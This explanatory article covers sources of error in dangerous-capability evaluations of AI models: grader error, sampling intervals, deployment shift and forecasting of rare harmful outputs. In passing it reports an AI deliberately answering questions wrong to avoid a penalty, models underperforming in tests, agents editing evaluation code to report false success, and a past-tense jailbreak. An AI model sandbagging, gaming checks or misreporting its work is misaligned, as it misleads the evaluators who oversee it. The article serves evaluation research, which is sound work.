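# Sources of error in dangerous-capability evaluations: calibration error and deployment shift

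## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation estimate, and how can it be wrong?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Testers look for skills such as breaking into computer networks, helping to build biological or chemical weapons, or manipulating people in conversation. AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release, and outside groups also run some, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for such testing when very few tests addressed harms on that scale. Companies and governments now base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

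A release decision depends on what will happen once people outside the laboratory have the model, but a test yields a score or rate (the reading) that testers obtained with their own tools on tasks they designed. The target quantity is exactly what the reading should estimate, such as how often a specified kind of user would succeed with the model at a specified harmful task, given specified tools, budget and period of use.

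### Four steps, on a simulated network attack

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. Testers choose a risk measure, build a stand-in task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the stand-in to the real thing. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example because AISI published both the result and its caveats about that result.

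The risk measure is the number evaluators would observe directly if they could. For network attacks, a natural choice is the share of attempts in which a hostile user who has the model and is already inside a company's network steals the company's protected data. A misuse gets a risk measure only if someone has listed it, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

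Testers cannot let a model attack real companies, so they build a simulated target. AISI's is "The Last Ones", a corporate network in which the attacker must take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which include reconnaissance, stealing credentials, moving between machines and finally taking control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, and an attempt that stalls halfway still earns credit for the milestones it reached.

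Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, computing power or further training. In this test, AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit is roughly a limit on how much work the model can do. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a month later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

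AISI extrapolated cautiously from this result. It concluded that the model was "at least capable" of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

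"At least" makes this a floor, whereas Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a ceiling, a number that the model's score on the risk measure will not exceed in a particular deployment. Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the task under those conditions. They do not establish the most that a determined user could get from it, and AISI saw performance still climbing when the tokens ran out. The test also had no defenders, so its result overstates how well the model would do against a network that has them. The ten attempts therefore give a fairly solid floor for poorly defended networks, but neither a floor nor a ceiling for hardened ones.

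### Why capability needs a ceiling and propensity needs a rate

AISI told the model to attack, so the model's successes are evidence of capability, meaning what it can do. They give almost no information about propensity, meaning how often it would do such a thing in given conditions, for instance attack a network that nobody had asked it to attack. Shevlane and colleagues based their proposal on this distinction, with dangerous-capability evaluations for capability and what they called alignment evaluations for propensity. The two kinds of evaluation require different statistics.

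For capability, the decision requires an estimate of the highest success rate that the users named in the target could reach. A person who sets out to misuse a model picks the prompt and the tools, and can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3, that is 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so real retries carry risk and are not independent. An average over ordinary users and ordinary prompts would still badly understate the danger, because people who set out to misuse a model are not a random sample of users. The highest achievable rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows every trick in advance. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers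 showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly more capable.

A model's propensity for bad behaviour matters even when no user is trying to elicit it. The expected number of bad events in ordinary use is the rate per use times the number of uses, so one misdeed per 100,000 conversations comes to about a hundred over ten million conversations. Testers may be able to construct a scenario in which the model misbehaves, but they can't infer from it how often similar situations come up. They need to estimate a frequency over a mix of situations that resembles real use. The situations also have to be convincing. To use an example from Shevlane and colleagues, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a genuine opportunity to prevent it. For a harm so grave that one occurrence is too many, testers also want an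 upper bound on the rate.

The division between capability and propensity is not clean. Redwood Research admits that it does not know how to draw it precisely and uses the working definition above. Propensity also affects capability scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations in which a model declined a task or stopped working on it, and the scoring counted this as inability. It also cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 planned, in its written reasoning, to get physics questions wrong on purpose because a good score would bring a penalty. Both kinds of behaviour lower the score, but they do not reduce what a user could obtain by getting past the model's reluctance.

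### Splitting the error in two

Suppose the target is a success rate, and suppose that after release somebody could learn its true value. The error of the evaluation then splits as follows:

reading in test − truth in use = (reading in test − truth in test) + (truth in test − truth in use)

"Truth in test" is the success rate that a flawless measurement, repeated indefinitely, would give under the test's own conditions. The identity needs no assumptions because it only subtracts and adds this term. It is useful because its two brackets have different causes and remedies. The first bracket is measurement error, which contains sampling error and calibration error. Sampling error comes from the chance draw of tasks, prompts and runs. Calibration error comes from the measuring procedure and follows the same rule in testing and in real use. The second bracket is deployment shift, the change in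 the true success rate when the users, tools, budgets or stakes change.

In an invented example, the reading is 12%, the true value under test conditions is 15%, and the true value in use is 25%. The total error is 12 − 25 = −13 points, of which 12 − 15 = −3 are measurement error and 15 − 25 = −10 are deployment shift. The −3 could come from a grader (the person or program that judges each output) that misses one success in five and so turns 15% into 12%. It could also be chance, since the standard error is about 3.6 points with 100 independent runs and a true rate of 15%. The −10 might come from users who have better tools or more money to spend than the testers had.

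Repeating the test a hundred times would remove nearly all the random error, and checking the grader against experts would let the tester correct for the successes the grader missed. After both corrections, the estimate would be 15% with a narrow margin of error, but still 10 percentage points too low.

The two parts of the error can also cancel. Suppose the true value in use is 12%, perhaps because real networks have defenders. The errors of −3 and +3 percentage points then add up to zero, and fixing the grader would make the prediction worse. A test result that matches later experience is therefore weak evidence that the test was sound.

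The measured success rate alone also can't separate the true rate from the grader's detection rate. A measured rate of 12% fits a true rate of 15% with a grader who catches 80% of successes, and it fits a true rate of 24% with a grader who catches half. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a parallel example from epidemiology, where a count of recorded cases may reflect many infections rarely detected or fewer infections detected more often. They also state the general case, in which o is everything the testers recorded and z is the quantity they did not observe. A full account of both has the form p(o) · q(z | o), where p(o) describes the records and q(z | o) is an assumption about z given those records. Summing over z gives p(o) for any q, so the records fit every q equally well, and more records of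 the same kind do not help. Mukundan and colleagues have hiring and health care in mind, but the same algebra applies to capability tests. There, z can be the success rate after release, and estimating it requires either evidence other than test records or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

### The split depends on the target

Whether a fault is an error in the measurement or a problem in applying the result to real use depends on how the testers define what they are measuring. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit. If testers claim to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a budget that cuts the agent off early makes the measurement invalid. If they claim only to measure this model with this software at this budget, the measurement is valid, but the limit affects whether the result applies to real use.

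In the invented example, suppose that 6 of the 10 points of deployment shift came from users with bigger token budgets. If "truth in test" is redefined as what the model could do under test conditions with as many tokens as it could use, its value is 21%. Measurement error grows to 12 − 21 = −9, deployment shift shrinks to 21 − 25 = −4, and the total is still −13. Either definition is acceptable, but two teams that leave it vague can argue at length over whether a test was inaccurate or merely narrow, even when they agree on every number. To avoid this, evaluators using the reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) state which users and settings their test represents poorly and how that limits the conclusions.

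The target should also specify a period, because methods for getting more out of a model keep improving after its release. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a test team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. It suggests treating deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly constant, and rerunning the evaluation as they change. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

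### Other words for the same things

Much of the literature uses the term "validity" instead of "error". Kirgis and colleagues say a test has internal validity if its scores reflect the capability it is meant to measure, and external validity if that capability carries over to real use. Leaving chance aside, these correspond to the two brackets, with poor internal validity appearing as measurement error and poor external validity as deployment shift.

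Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity, as does a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. Construct validity concerns whether the system assesses the property it claims to assess. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship within the setting studied, and external validity concerns whether that support extends to other people, places and times. Some of what Kirgis and colleagues call internal validity is construct validity under these definitions.

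Construct validity needs a separate name because the error identity applies only when all its terms refer to the same property. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. As AISI pointed out, the failure therefore does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. No correction to the failing score would make it a measure of that skill.

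In machine learning, "calibration" also commonly refers to how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Here, calibration error means a fault in the evaluation, like that of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light. An evaluation can have this fault even if the model it tests is perfectly calibrated in the first sense.

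### What the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found

Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts and drew on evidence published before December 2025. They apply this conclusion to both capabilities and propensities, and attribute the gap to three limitations.

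Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't measure the capability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability when tested. These are mostly measurement errors, as defined above, and they can make scores too high or too low.

Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. This is evidence about the models' propensities, not about whether they had become more capable of anything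 dangerous.

Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. In another study, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Neither bracketed term in the identity covers such a failure until somebody thinks of it and specifies a target that includes it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that laboratory tests often overestimate how useful an AI system will be in practice. They mention an agent whose code worked but needed significant human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. They also claim that tests may miss dangerous capabilities, because results depend heavily on the examples and prompts chosen, which makes it difficult to prove that a system cannot do something. Both claims can be true because employers and attackers need different levels of reliability. A model that completes a task in 3 of 10 attempts is inadequate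 for an employer who needs it to succeed nearly every time, but it may well be good enough for an attacker who can retry until one attempt works. Evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI systems do office work is therefore a poor reason to lower an estimate of a dangerous capability.

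## How much of a result is chance, and how rare a failure can a test rule out?

In AISI's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and its newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but this difference over ten attempts each isn't enough to establish that. An exact 95% interval, a range built to contain the true rate in at least 95% of such tests, runs from 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and from 26% to 88% for the newer version. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

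A simpler formula works with larger samples. For n independent tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is roughly p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A pass rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points on 100 tasks and half that on 400.

### Related tasks carry less information

The simple formula understates the standard error when tasks resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it, so the questions are not independent. For one Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 points under the simple formula and 1.34 points when Miller grouped the questions by passage. The second figure is 3.05 times as large, which is what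 the simple formula would give if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that puts the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test with about three questions per passage.

The correction adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same cluster, and the term is large when the two tasks' scores are strongly correlated. If every cluster has m tasks and the scores within a cluster have correlation r, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If a cyber evaluation has 200 tasks, ten on each of 20 simulated networks, and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 200 tasks give about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

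Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. Repeats shrink only the second part. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, now handles both kinds of cluster.

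AISI's ten attempts were all on the same network, so they form a single cluster. The interval from 7% to 65% applies only to that network at that token budget. Ten more attempts on it would not show how much the success rate varies among weakly defended networks.

### A fixed set of tasks, or all tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

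The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be nearly the same, but their uncertainties differ. Benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of questions, so the only chance element is how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the test, so its interval is wider. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary that accompanied the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A release decision almost always needs generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in the test.

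The publication recommends generalized linear mixed models for this. Such a model relates the chance of a correct answer to the AI system's underlying capability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider distribution. Fitting it gives estimates of generalized accuracy, of each question's difficulty, and of how much variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on the same question. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave much the same accuracy estimates as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. These models require extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check.

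For dangerous capabilities, separating the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task may be more useful than narrowing the interval. A 30% pass rate could mean that the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task 30% of the time. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts at each task would solve 30% of the tasks in the first case and about 97% in the second. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases only by running each task repeatedly.

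### Graders and prompts vary too

Tasks are not the only thing that testers sample. They also pick a wording for the instructions and a grader, often another language model, and a different choice would have given a somewhat different score. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, assigns a variance to each of these. In its simplest form,

variance of the average score = V(task)/number of tasks + V(prompt)/number of prompts + V(grader)/number of graders + V(repeat)/total number of runs

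Full versions add terms for combinations, such as a grader who is harsh on one type of task. Each part shrinks only when testers sample more of the thing that causes it. Suppose the variance between tasks is 0.09 and the variance between graders is 0.0004, so that a typical grader's average lies about 2 percentage points above or below the average of all graders. Leaving out prompts and repeats, the standard errors are:

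| | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Four graders | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Going from one grader to four barely reduces the error when there are 100 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, it reduces the error more than adding any number of tasks would, because with one grader, more tasks can't bring the error below 0.020.

A tester who ignores variation among graders would report a standard error of 0.0095 for 1,000 tasks. The resulting "95%" interval would contain the true value only about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for 100 tasks. Adding tasks makes the interval less reliable because it narrows around the score one grader would give. The variance among graders also doesn't capture any bias they all share.

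Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same deterioration in real data from 4,676 matches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three language models judged each match under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the truth. Intervals based on a single judge and wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the truth only 78% of the time.

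In a second application, closer to dangerous capabilities, Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, collected replies from four language models, and had three judge models rate the 141 usable replies as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Differences between replies within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, judges' disagreements about particular replies for 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording of the instructions for 12.4%. Variation between repeated identical calls contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by a further 5% at 120 times the cost.

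Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary in general, although the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them. The percentages also depend heavily on the kind of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording for under 3%. A cyber test in which software checks whether the agent retrieved the protected data is probably more like MMLU. AILuminate is the better guide for tests in which a language model grades long written answers about biology.

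In tests of agents, results also vary with the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six harnesses. The published intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but intervals that also included variance from tasks and harnesses separated none. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also based its intervals on repeated attempts at the same problems and warned that they could be too narrow.

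Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied comparisons between AI systems. In a comparison a grader's general harshness cancels out, because it affects every system alike. What remains is each grader's tendency to favour particular systems. With one grader and unlimited questions, reliability, meaning the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems, approaches

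V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × grader))

and no number of questions can lift it higher. To measure this ceiling, Anand had language models grade the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times over. For the six current-generation graders, the ceiling ranged from 0.80 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, to 0.93 on questions that Anand had picked for separating systems well. MT-Bench's figure, 0.798 before rounding, falls just short of the conventional standard of 0.8, and reaching that standard with 30 questions took five graders. Adding a deliberately weak grader, an outdated one and a near-duplicate pulled the ceiling down to 0.600, so the figure means little unless one knows which graders went into it.

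Asking graders which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, nearly removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000, on 11 systems). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers have to run each comparison in both orders.

It's unclear how much this helps with dangerous capabilities. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on the market can use pairwise comparisons. But if the decision depends on a fixed threshold, say a 20% success rate, a ranking isn't enough, and the grader's general harshness no longer cancels out. Messing's decomposition, which counts harshness as error, is then the relevant one.

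### What a clean test rules out

Testers often see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses takes about three million clean runs.

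*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula in a more general form, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). With α = 0.10, it gives the 3/n above. A two-sided 95% interval has α = 0.05 and an upper limit of about 3.7/n, so two reports of the same test with no failures can give different limits and both be correct.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use, and the grader catches every failure. A grader that catches four in five failures raises the limit to 3/(0.8n). Running ten prompts ten times each provides much less evidence about other prompts than running a hundred different prompts once. Sampling settings also matter. With one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how random the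 model's choice of words is). OpenAI's method of regenerating replies to recorded conversations before a release is similarly restricted, because it can only count what appears in its sample.

The same arithmetic applies to capability. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

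Nazeri and colleagues also compute a lower limit on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of any particular reply. They search for harmful replies and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search was. Because it is only a lower limit, it can't rule out a failure.

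### Extrapolating from a small test to a million uses

Three million clean runs are often impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look safe in a single run, but it is much riskier than one that the model refuses 999,999 times in a million.

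Jones and colleagues then look at how much worse the worst prompt gets as the number of prompts grows. They convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the points at the top of the range should fall on a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

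Suppose, for example, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 of producing the harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful reply about once in 60 tries, although a test with one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies.

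To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each asking how to make the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, understating the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

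Most of these forecasts were for a proxy that takes little computation, the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. In a smaller check with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also forecast a propensity, the probability that a model given one of 100,000 job descriptions would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error was 0.05, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the answers may not resemble open-ended behaviour.

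All of this assumes that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same distribution, so the method addresses sampling error but not deployment shift. Jones and colleagues point out that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, which would make past prompts poor predictors of the worst future one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, aimed to replace the stand-in with a direct estimate. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Judging errors could account for some of that rise, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000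 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. If it errs equally often on both models, these errors can explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points.

Taking 10,000 replies to every request requires a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies often. They then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would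 produce no failures 95% of the time. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which many outside evaluators lack.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For the model Phi-4, one request had about a one-in-a-million probability of harm, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a 19% probability. One prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% for testing and 70% for a simulated deployment, and still accurately predicted the worst case among the unseen prompts. This trial was easy because the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and because, with 25 versions of each request, nearly every request would have had versions in both.

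Forecasts were less accurate under harder conditions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the straight-line forecast to real user prompts from WildChat labelled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

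They trace such errors to three causes. First, noise in the few highest scores pushes the usual version of the forecast too high on average. Second, the scores may not follow a straight line, and if they climb faster than the line at the top, the forecast comes out too low. Third, real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, in which case the forecast describes only the other kinds.

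By the 3/n rule, if 1,000 randomly drawn test prompts contain no example of some style of attack, that style could still make up 0.3% of real prompts, or 3,000 in every million. Measuring the model's behavior on those 1,000 prompts doesn't show how it would respond to the missing style, unless it happens to treat that style like the others. Extrapolation can therefore estimate failure rates below the 3/n limit only for the kinds of prompts in the sample.

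Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and fine-tune the model until the forecast from the test set matches the deployment set. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training needs a deployment-sized sample of prompts, which a developer may not have before release. A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter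 model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the fine-tuned version in none.

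## Which measurement errors stay the same from testing to real use?

A single correction for calibration error is enough only if the error follows the same rule after release. Some errors do, because they come from the scoring code or the analysis. Others depend on the tested model's outputs, so a correction derived from one model can be wrong for the next.

### Correcting for a grader that misjudges

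Two numbers describe a grader that labels each output a success or a failure. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate consists of the successes the grader caught plus the failures it wrongly passed:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

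Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, an observed success rate of 2% implies a true rate of 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 runs, the grader would catch about 101 of 127 real successes and wrongly pass about 99 of the 9,873 failures. The observed rate is too high even though the grader misses a fifth of the real successes, because nearly half of the successes it records are actually failures.

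For a rare outcome, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.4%, but lowering the specificity by half a percentage point, to 98.5%, cuts the estimate by about half, to 0.6%. If the specificity were 98%, false alarms would account for every recorded success.

Specificity is also hard to estimate precisely. Suppose experts review 200 outputs they judge to be failures and find that the grader passed two. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.4%, even before allowing for chance in the 2% reading. Using several graders reduces the variation between them, but deciding which is right requires external ground truth, as Messing points out.

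### When test and real use agree

Suppose a developer uses the same grader to track a rare misbehaviour in testing and after release, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. In testing, the true rate is 5 per 100,000 replies. The grader correctly flags 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags about 50 harmless replies, so the measured rate is about 54 per 100,000. If the true rate after release is also 5, the measured rate will again be about 54. The test result then matches the result in real use, but both are more than ten times the true rate.

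Suppose the true rate rises to 50 per 100,000 after release. The grader catches 40 and still flags about 50 harmless replies, so the measured rate rises from 54 to 90. The forecast of 54 looks fairly close to the outcome of 90, although the misbehaviour has become ten times as common. Any method that uses the same grader before and after release, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, can give the same false reassurance.

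The correction formula recovers both true rates only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Experts who checked 10,000 harmless replies would expect to find five false alarms, a count compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16 to 117 per 100,000. Having people check only the flagged replies takes much less work. Per 100,000 replies, they would find 4 real cases among 54 flags before release and 40 among 90 afterwards, which shows the tenfold rise without an estimate of the false-alarm rate. This check doesn't count the cases the grader missed, but that doesn't distort the comparison as long as the grader misses the same share both times.

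### Broken tasks and shortcuts in agents' logs

A grader can also score an output correctly but mismeasure the agent's capability, because the task is faulty or the agent found a way round it. A pass or fail result won't reveal this, so Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to analyse logs, which record an agent's instructions, steps, tool calls, final submission and grading. They read hundreds of logs from public leaderboards and compared what they saw with published findings from AISI and other testing groups.

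Some of the faults raised scores. In hacking contests, agents found online blog posts containing the secret strings that prove success. Coding agents looked up later versions of the code in the project's history, and some agents edited the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. Other faults lowered scores. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the scoring accepted too narrow a range of answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

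These are collected examples, so they don't establish how common each fault is or whether the upward errors outweigh the downward ones. They are enough to show that broken tasks don't always inflate a model's score.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined in detail τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent deals with an airline's customers. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused leading agents' performance to be understated by nearly 50%. Requiring five successes magnifies the effect of small faults. If an agent always succeeds but the scoring wrongly fails one run in ten at random, the agent will pass all five attempts only 59% of the time.

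If an evaluation counts a task as solved after a single success, because an attacker needs only one, false alarms accumulate across attempts. With ten attempts per task, a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failures will credit a completely incapable model with at least one success on about 10% of the tasks.

Reading the logs selectively can introduce a new bias. Testers who look only at failed runs will find successes that the scoring missed and raise the score, while those who look only at successful runs will find shortcuts and lower it. An unbiased correction requires a random sample of both.

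### Human times and fitted curves

The best-documented case of measurement error comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes corrections to its own results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50% on METR's fitted curve. Task length is the time a human expert takes to complete the task. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

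In January, METR (2026) revised the suite of 170 tasks, removing 15, updating 53 and adding 73. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring code. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, so the effect of the repairs can't be isolated from them. But because the horizons moved in different directions, no single conversion factor would turn old scores into new ones.

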